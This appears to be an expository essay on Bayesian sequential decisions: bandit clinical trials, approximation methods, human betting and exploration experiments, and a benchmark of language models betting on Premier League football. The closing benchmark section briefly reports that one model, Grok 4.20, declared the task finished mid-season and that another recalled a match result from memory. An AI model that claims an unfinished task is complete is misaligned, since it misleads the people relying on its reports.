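| Rule | 0.5 and 0.7, 60 patients | 0.5 and 0.7, 1,200 patients | 0.1 and 0.3, 60 patients | 0.1 and 0.3, 1,200 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
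| Bayes-optimal, flat priors | 2.30 | 4.65 | 2.02 | 4.16 |
| Equal chance of each treatment | 6.0 | 120 | 6.0 | 120 |
| Myopic | 3.27 | 54.4 | 1.84 | 6.98 |
| Knowledge gradient | 2.41 | 24.1 | 2.15 | 2.89 |
| UCB with α = 2 | 3.96 | 28.6 | 4.04 | 28.8 |
| UCB with α = 0.18 | 2.60 | 7.45 | 2.14 | 4.95 |
| Fewest failures first, then myopic | 2.47 | 6.77 | 2.13 | 6.29 |

With 60 patients, several simple rules come within half a success of the optimum. With 1,200 patients and success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the myopic rule loses almost twelve times as many successes as the Bayes-optimal policy, and standard UCB loses about six times as many. A poor rule could therefore look good enough if it is tested only on small trials.

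The myopic rule does badly at 0.5 and 0.7 because a single failure of an untried treatment lowers its estimated success rate to 1/3. If the other treatment works half the time, the doctor may never return to the first. At 0.1 and 0.3, the doctor tries both treatments because both fail often. The worse one fails so often that the doctor abandons the better one for good only if its estimate falls to about 0.1, which takes around nine failures.

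The rule in the last row was new and is easy to use. For the first √(4N) patients, or about 69 out of 1,200, the doctor chooses whichever treatment has fewer failures, and then follows the myopic rule. Jacko chose the small coefficient in the second UCB rule by numerical tuning, and it lies outside the range for which theorems guarantee the rule's performance.

In the last two columns, some simple rules beat the Bayes-optimal policy. This is possible because that policy is optimal only on average over the prior. Its average loss over the prior is about five successes in a trial of 3,000 patients.

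Its regret also doesn't always rise with the length of the trial. For success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, it is 2.58 with 240 patients and 2.54 with 1,200. A longer trial gives the doctor more reason to experiment early, so the doctor is less likely to settle on the worse treatment. Lai and Robbins proved that regret grows logarithmically as the number of rounds tends to infinity, but this growth may not show up in trials of this size.

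### What researchers have computed since

*Exact Statistical Analysis for Response-Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Baas, Jacko and Villar, 2024) runs the same recursion forward to find the probability of every possible final record under a given policy. These probabilities make it possible to set the threshold for declaring one treatment better so that the false-positive rate stays below a chosen limit. The paper reports results for up to 960 participants on a standard computer, whereas an earlier method had stopped at 85.

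*Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) adds such limits to the optimisation itself. A limit on false positives applies to the trial as a whole, so ordinary backward induction can't impose it one stage at a time. The paper gives an exact method and a faster one based on backward recursion. The faster method is often close to optimal, and the paper gives a bound on how far it falls short.

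Adding arms is still a bigger obstacle than adding patients. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Rejoinder*, report that finding the next decision in a two-arm trial of 1,200 patients takes ten minutes and one gigabyte of memory, but that computation remains a serious bottleneck for trials with several arms. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) called even three arms intractable at 100 rounds. That now seems too pessimistic, because the three-arm problem has 1.7 billion states, about a hundredth of the number in Jacko's largest stored policy. With five arms, the problem would have 47 trillion states, more than his largest computation of any kind.

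### Why hidden states are harder

When the decision-maker can see the state, the time needed for backward induction grows only polynomially with the number of states, decisions and stages. Problems with hidden states are harder. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that even deciding whether some policy achieves a given expected cost is PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden. This remains true when there are fewer stages than states.

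PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the calculation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. A method that solved every hidden-state problem quickly could therefore be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, including finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

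The theorem concerns the worst case, so special cases can still be easy. Two arms and 100 rounds can produce 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60, different histories, but these lead to only 176,851 different final records because the order of the results doesn't matter. When the order does matter, as in the problem of the wearing machine, a plan may have to distinguish an enormous number of histories.

### Approximating the value of what remains

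The usual approach to a large problem is to still compare current decisions using the Bellman equation, but approximate V_{N−1}, the value of the next information state. Calculating V_{N−1} exactly takes the most computation because it requires all the later values too.

Limited lookahead calculates the next few stages exactly and replaces everything after them with a simple estimate. In the earlier coin problem, where a toss costs $1 and a wrong guess costs $100, a player using this method plans as if at most d tosses remained, then replans after each result. The stopping rules for short deadlines determine the expected losses.

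| Tosses the player looks ahead | Lead at which the player stops | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $41.00 |
| 2 | 2 | $34.62 |
| 3 to 9 | 3 | $31.00 |
| 10 or more | 4 | $29.90 |

Looking three tosses ahead removes most of the loss, but removing the last $1.10 of it requires looking ten ahead. The knowledge gradient rule is based on looking one observation ahead, as if learning ended there.

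Rollout replaces V_{N−1} with the value of following some simple policy from the next stage. The decision-maker simulates each possible action many times, following the simple policy from then until the end, and chooses the action with the best average result. In the three-round choice between the known game A and the unknown game B, the myopic policy attends A every time and earns 0.0604 nats. Attending B once and then following the myopic policy earns 0.1505 nats, the optimum in this example, so rollout correctly chooses B first even though the myopic policy would choose A.

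If the averages are accurate, rollout never does worse than the simple policy. At each stage, it chooses an action at least as good as the simple policy's, assuming the simple policy takes over afterwards. Induction from the last stage shows that continuing with rollout instead does at least as well.

But rollout can miss a plan that needs several unusual steps in a row. The gambler from earlier can buy the bits that decide a race at 0.105 nats each. If the result depends on whether three bits have an odd sum, buying all three is worth 0.377 nats after costs. A one-step rule buys nothing, and would buy nothing more after the first bit. A gambler who simulates that rule after the first purchase finds only the cost of the bit, so rollout buys nothing either.

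A fitted value function replaces the table with a formula that has fewer numbers to calculate. The simplest version solves the equation on a grid of states and interpolates between them. This works for a few counts, but ten arms have 20 counts, and a grid with five values for each would have about 95 trillion points. Larger problems therefore need a formula with a limited number of coefficients, such as a weighted sum of chosen features or a neural network, and the choice of formula limits how accurate the approximation can be.

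*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) shows this limit in an experiment. The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to reproduce standard learning rules that use linear value functions. On 100 new tasks, the transformer closely matched those rules, but both fell short of the best policy for each task. The paper attributes this gap to the linear value functions, since the original rules left it too. The researchers computed the best policy by exact dynamic programming with full knowledge of the task, so the gap doesn't measure the distance from Bayes-optimal learning.

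### Searching a tree of beliefs

Tree search concentrates the calculation on the futures that seem most relevant to the current decision. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP). BAMCP replaces the expectation in the Bellman equation with random samples, and the values of later states with averages of simulated rewards.

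Each simulation begins by drawing one possible world from the current posterior, such as a success probability for every arm. The program then simulates a future in that world. At states it has visited before, it chooses the action with the highest total of average reward and a UCB-style bonus for rarely tried actions. At a new state, it adds a branch to the tree and finishes with a rollout. The result updates the averages along the path, and over many simulations the program chooses the better actions increasingly often.

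The program saves a great deal of computation by never applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. It doesn't need to, because the sampled parameters in the simulations that reach each branch already follow the posterior for that branch. For example, suppose an arm has a flat prior on its success probability θ. Simulations that draw a high θ are more likely to reach the branch where the first play succeeds. The average θ among the simulations that reach this branch is 2/3, which is the posterior mean after one success.

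Guez and colleagues proved that the value at the root comes within any chosen precision of the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows. They also checked the program's decisions against Gittins indices in a choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and an uncertain arm, with a discount factor of 0.95. The program was slow to find the better option only when the two were almost equally good. For an arm with a Beta(17, 19) posterior, for example, the better option is worth 10.088 and the other 10.084, so the wrong choice loses only 0.004.

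On larger tasks, the exact optimum was unknown, so BAMCP could be compared only with other approximations. In a maze with 264 states and three flags to collect, it earned an average of 965 over 20,000 steps, compared with 818 for the best competitor. It also handled an infinite grid where rewards in the same row or column were related, though giving it the wrong prior lowered its reward. According to the paper, this kind of search can take a very long time to find a good plan hidden among poor ones. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later applied the approach to learning from recorded data.

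### Networks trained on many tasks

Another approach does the computing in advance. A programmer draws thousands of tasks from the prior and trains a neural network with memory to earn as much reward as possible across them. Within each task, the network receives its own past actions and rewards, but not the success probabilities or Bayes' rule. The policy with the highest average reward over tasks drawn from the prior is by definition Bayes-optimal, so training moves the network towards that policy without solving the Bellman equation. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that the network's memory then comes to act as an information state.

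Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using problems with known solutions, including two-armed bandits with 20 rounds. The trained networks had essentially the same regret as a player using Gittins indices, which are not always exactly optimal when the number of rounds is fixed. The researchers could also translate between the networks' internal states and the counts of successes and failures, but translating counts into internal states was often about as accurate for untrained networks, which weakens this part of the evidence. The 20-round bandit has only 10,626 states, and the close match doesn't guarantee similar results on problems too large to solve exactly.

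More recent work suggests that a network can earn nearly the right rewards without keeping the right summary. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examines three versions of a transformer trained to predict the best action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. A perfect predictor would give each arm its posterior probability of being best, so choosing arms with those probabilities would be Thompson sampling. The transformers' performance was often close to that of Thompson sampling, which itself only approximates the Bayes-optimal policy.

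Yet all three versions could respond differently to records with the same counts, such as the same results in a different order. Two of them also broke a basic rule of Bayesian learning, that today's estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. With a flat prior and one win, for example, the estimate is 2/3. The next result will raise it to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lower it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages to 2/3. A learner that breaks this rule can predict which way its estimate will move, so it hasn't made full use of its evidence.

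## Do people and AI models decide as the recursion prescribes?

People can do much worse than the best policy even when they know the odds and a computer can solve the problem exactly. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold type that it would land heads 60% of the time. On each flip, people could bet any part of their money on heads or tails at even money, and they had time for about 300 flips. They kept what they had at the end, up to $250, but learned of this cap only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

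Most of the players were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. In simulations, a player who always bet the same share of their money on heads, between 10% and 20%, had about a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Only 21% of the actual players reached it, while 28% lost practically everything and the remaining 51% finished with $75 on average. The average payout across all players was $91.

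### How the players lost money

The average stake was 15% of a player's money, which would have worked well if held constant. But most players varied their stakes erratically. Someone who alternates between staking nothing and staking 30% also averages 15%, yet has expected log-growth of only 0.007 nats per flip, compared with 0.019 for a steady 15%. Quite a few players thought they should raise their stakes after losses, and 18 staked everything on a single flip.

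Two thirds of the players bet on tails at some point, and almost half did so more than five times. A 20% stake on tails loses 0.061 nats on average, about as much as three such stakes on heads gain. Doubt about the coin's bias may not explain these bets, since three quarters of those who answered a question about it afterwards said they believed the 60% figure they had been given. The 13 players who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so right after a run of heads, as if tails were due.

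The players may have had some goal other than log-growth, and Samuelson's Tom, Dick and Harriet show that people can reasonably choose different stakes. But nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to bet on tails, because the same stake on heads wins the same amount with a higher probability. Some of the 18 who staked everything may have acted sensibly, since a player who has less than half the cap and wants the highest expected payout should stake everything on the last flip.

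Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them did poorly anyway. Haghani and Dewey found no mention of it in the outlines of finance courses at five leading American business schools, and wondered whether Samuelson's criticism was the reason. After discussing the Kelly rule with the players, they thought the players would do better on a second attempt, but this was only an impression. The sample was also small, with 17 players making up the 28% who went bust.

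### The best policy with a cap

Without a cap, the game could have been very expensive for the experimenters. A player who bet 20% of their money on each of 300 flips would have had an expected payout of $3.2 million, although the median payout would have been only $10,504.

The Kelly fraction is a poor choice for a player close to the $250 payout cap. With $240, the Kelly stake is $48. Winning adds only $10 to the payout, while losing costs the full $48, so the bet lowers the expected payout by $13.20. A $10 stake adds the same $10 if it wins but risks only $10, so it raises the expected payout by $2. The same reasoning applies to a player who maximises the expected logarithm of the payout. The recursion still works with a cap, but it no longer splits into identical single-bet problems, because the value of later bets depends on how close the player is to $250.

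*The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, published on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, solves the game by backward induction for a player who wants the highest expected payout in dollars. If V_N(w) is the value of having w dollars with N flips left, then V_0(w) = w and

V_N(w) = max over s of [0.6 V_{N−1}(min(w + s, 250)) + 0.4 V_{N−1}(w − s)],

where the stake s is between 0 and w. The table gives the results for a player with $25, using whole-dollar stakes.

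| Flips left | Best first stake | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $30.00 |
| 3 | $25 | $43.20 |
| 10 | $14 | $62.60 |
| 50 | $6 | $138.80 |
| 100 | $4 | $191.30 |
| 150 | $3 | $219.70 |

With three flips left, three wins in a row would bring the player only to $200, so the cap doesn't matter and the player should stake everything to maximise expected wealth. With 150 flips left, the best stake is below the Kelly stake of $5, because the player will probably reach the cap eventually and earns nothing extra by getting there sooner. The main danger is an early run of losses.

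With 300 flips, the best policy earns $246.61 on average. Haghani and Dewey put the value of staking a steady 10% to 20% at just under $240, so this simple rule loses only about 3%. The players averaged 37% of the optimum. This comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since the exact solution assumes that the player knows the cap from the start and makes all 300 flips. The players averaged 119 flips, partly because those who went bust had to stop. The best policy for 119 flips is worth about $204, more than twice what they earned.

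The website also covers the case of a player who has to learn the chance of heads from the results. For one plausible prior, having to learn the odds reduces the expected payout by only about $1, far less than erratic staking does.

### Do people explore too little or too much?

In the coin game, players see every result even if they stake only a cent. Bandit experiments instead test whether people will give up a better immediate prospect to learn about an alternative. In Meyer and Shi's 1995 paper, *Sequential Choice Under Ambiguity*, subjects made a fixed number of imaginary trips and tried to get as many on-time departures as possible. They knew how often one airline left on time but could learn about the other only by flying with it.

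For example, the known airline might leave on time 60% of the time, and the traveller might have a flat prior for the other's on-time rate. With three trips left, the traveller should stay with the known airline. With four left, the traveller should try the unknown one first, which adds 0.03 on-time departures on average. This gives up an average of 0.1 on-time departures on the first trip for a chance to find a better airline for the other three.

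Meyer and Shi found that people experimented too little with promising options and too much with unpromising ones. Participants also switched airlines more often when departures were less punctual overall. *Simple Models of Discrete Choice and Their Performance in Bandit Experiments* (Gans, Knox and Croson, 2007) reports similar errors in a 1973 experiment by Horowitz, where people were more short-sighted than the best policy but also chose inferior options too often. Choosing partly at random would by itself produce both errors, so they needn't mean that people misjudge the value of information.

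Anderson (2001), in *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, found clearer evidence of too little exploration. His subjects valued uncertain arms at less than their Gittins indices, and a likely reason is that they disliked uncertain odds. Such a person might prefer a sure 40 cents per play to the earlier machine that either always pays $1 or never pays, even though its index is 53 cents.

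Another test of foresight compares a problem that requires it with one that doesn't. Banks, Olson and Porter (1997), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Two-Armed Bandit Program*, used a two-armed bandit in which the myopic choice was always the best one, and a one-armed bandit in which it never was. They estimated each person's cutpoint, the belief at which the person switches from one option to the other. Cutpoints in the two problems differed in the direction the theory predicts, so people seemed to take some account of future choices.

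In these problems the future always looks the same length, so the best cutpoint never changes, but many individuals' cutpoints shifted during the experiment. Even so, the set of decision rules that best explained the group's choices was consistent with the theory.

### Simple rules fit better than the Gittins index

Gans and colleagues compared several rules with people's actual choices. Students at an American university repeatedly chose between two decks of cards on a web page and earned 10 cents for each winning card. Each student played three problems, in random order. The decks' chances of winning were 15% and 40% in one problem, 40% for both in another, and 40% and 65% in the third. The instructions said that each deck had already won twice in three draws, and that every round had a 1% chance of being the last. That chance of ending is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.99, so the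 researchers could use the Gittins index as a benchmark.

The analysis covered 195 students and 67,665 choices. The students earned an average of $20.50, including a $5 fee for taking part. Choosing at random would have earned $19.10 on average, and knowing the better deck from the start would have earned $22.26. The students therefore got a little less than half of the possible gain over random choice, although no policy could have got all of it without knowing the better deck in advance.

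The Gittins index fitted worst of the rules tested, while exponential smoothing and a "hot hand" rule fitted best. Under the hot hand rule, a player leaves a deck only after a set number of losses in a row. With the number set at one, this is the rule Robbins began with. The hot hand rule's good fit may be partly an artefact, because people tended to stay with one deck for many rounds, so any rule that usually predicts staying will often be right.

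Exponential smoothing updates the estimate for the deck just played by

new estimate = a × result + (1 − a) × old estimate,

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Recent results therefore count for more than old ones. If a is 0.2 and the estimate starts at 0.5, a win followed by a loss gives 0.48, while a loss followed by a win gives 0.52. A Bayesian who knows that the decks never change would reach the same estimate in either case. Smoothing would make more sense for someone who suspects that the decks are changing, just as a recent defect says more than an old one about a machine that wears out.

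The students did respond to the quality of the decks. They chose the same deck an average of 13.3 times in a row when the chances were 40% and 65%, compared with 7.6 times when both were 40%. They also switched less over time, from 12.7 times in the first half of a problem to 10.0 in the second. That is a small decline for people gathering evidence, because each new result should change their estimates less as results accumulate.

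The poor fit of the Gittins index doesn't prove that the students were irrational. To calculate the index, Gans and colleagues assumed that every student had the same Beta(2, 1) prior, although the instructions never mentioned a beta distribution. They also fixed the discount factor, while several of the simpler rules had a parameter they could adjust to fit the choices. They described their test as one of fit, not rationality. Different rules worked best for sizeable groups of students.

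### Does learning pay for investors?

An investor faces a harder version of the same task, because the average return and risk of shares are both uncertain and may change. In *Sequential learning, predictability, and optimal portfolio returns*, Johannes, Korteweg and Polson tested whether learning would have helped an investor who divided money between the US stock market and a safe asset over almost 80 years. Each month, their simulated investor revised a posterior using only the data available so far, then chose the portfolio with the highest expected power utility.

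The posterior was too complicated to summarise with a few counts, so the researchers used a particle filter, which represents it by a large sample of possible parameter values and hidden states. Values that make the latest return more likely get more weight in the next sample.

They compared several models of returns. The simplest assumes that the average return and the volatility are constant but unknown. The most successful lets volatility change and predicts returns from companies' net payouts to shareholders, which include share buybacks and subtract new share issues. For an investor with a relative risk aversion of 4, the simplest model's portfolio was worth as much as a safe return of 4.77% a year, and the most successful model's was worth as much as 6.85%. The monthly Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation, rose from 0.089 to 0.155. Over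 80 years, a safe return of 6.85% would produce almost five times as much wealth as one of 4.77%.

These gains came from combining predictable returns, changing volatility and an allowance for uncertainty about the parameters. When volatility was assumed constant, allowing for that uncertainty brought no statistically significant improvement, even with payouts as a predictor. Changing volatility did not help without predictable returns. The gains do not measure the value of learning alone, because the investor with the simplest model also learned and allowed for parameter uncertainty.

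The investor also did not follow the full recursion, even at horizons of up to two years, because Johannes and colleagues found it infeasible to compute with several unknown parameters. They therefore tested belief updating, not hedging demand.

Another reason for caution is that researchers introduced the net payout measure only in 2007, when most of the 80 years had passed. The investor estimated each model without using future returns, but an investor in the 1930s would have had no obvious reason to choose that measure.

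### AI models in a betting market

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can make money by betting on football. The models started with a simulated bankroll and went through the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time. They could write and run programs, and had data on earlier matches, players and odds. Before each matchday they saw the bookmakers' odds and placed bets, and afterwards they received the results and new statistics.

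The reward for each matchday was the change in log-wealth,

r_t = ln(W_{t+1}/W_t),

where W_t is the bankroll before matchday t. The rewards add up to the log-growth over the season. Learning was passive, since a model received the same new data whatever it staked, so the myopic rule was optimal. The hard part was to estimate the probabilities well enough to beat the bookmakers.

Each of five models played the season five times. Every model lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit.

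| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

These averages are of returns, not log-growth. Under the benchmark's own reward, a run that loses everything scores minus infinity, so the three models at the bottom of the table would all average minus infinity.

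### How much of the loss comes from the odds?

The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so a bettor with no special knowledge would lose about 5% of each stake on average. Suppose a match has two equally likely outcomes and the margin falls equally on both. A winning £1 bet then returns £1.90, and a bet is worthwhile only if it has more than a 52.7% chance of winning. A full-Kelly bettor who wrongly puts the chance at 55% will stake about 5% of the bankroll. After 115 such bets, the average number GPT-5.4 placed, the expected log-growth corresponds to a 34% loss of the bankroll.

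The benchmark also required at least one bet on every matchday, but this rule explains very little of the losses because penny bets were allowed. A model that found no profitable bets could have bet a penny on each of the 120 matchdays and lost at most £1.20, about half a percent of the actual starting bankroll of £220. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage over the market and switched to penny bets.

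The last column of the table suggests that the models' forecasts were a problem as well as the margin. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. At fair odds, a gambler who divides all their money in proportion to their forecasts has an average log-growth equal to the market's log loss minus their own. All five models had a higher log loss than the market on the bets they placed, so Kelly betting on their forecasts would have lost money even without the margin. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the models because they bet on matches where they disagreed with the market, which is where their errors are likely to be largest.

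### Plans that the models did not carry out

Many runs also failed at staking. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule, but nine of the 25 runs set stakes without it or any other systematic method. In seven runs, the model wrote a program to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it when betting. In one of these, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly fraction, then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

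In 22 runs, the model had no general method for newly promoted teams, which had few or no recent Premier League results. Luton had none at all in the data. Runs in which the model kept adapting to new results lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs in which it never adapted. The stronger models also adapted most, so this difference doesn't show how much adapting helps.

Grady and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 did no better when they gave it more than 30 research papers or changed the software through which it worked. They also showed it their scoring guide, which was written with help from professional bettors and gave points for methods such as fractional Kelly betting and corrections for chance findings. With the guide, the model's average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. This suggests that some of the original loss came from poor methods, though three runs are few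 for results that vary so much.

People also found the task difficult. A person with two years' experience with football models spent a week on it and made 5.1% from 39 bets, though their own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money on them. An AI researcher who was new to betting lost 4.3%. The Dixon–Coles model, an old statistical method, lost 15.4%. By the paper's own figures, both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Dixon–Coles, although the paper states at one point that Dixon–Coles beat every AI model tested.

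These results all come from the same season, so the five runs of each model are not five independent tests. The season also ended before the models' training cutoffs, and GPT-5.4 recalled the score of one match before betting on it. The models had instructions to follow a statistical method instead of relying on memory, and the researchers saw no sign that any of them cheated.

According to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026), the first version of the study covered eight systems. Grady and colleagues later left three out of the main results because those systems could not reliably complete a season. Arcee's Trinity placed no bets in two of its three runs, and Grok 4.20 declared the task finished mid-season in two of its three. The figures are for models available in April 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.
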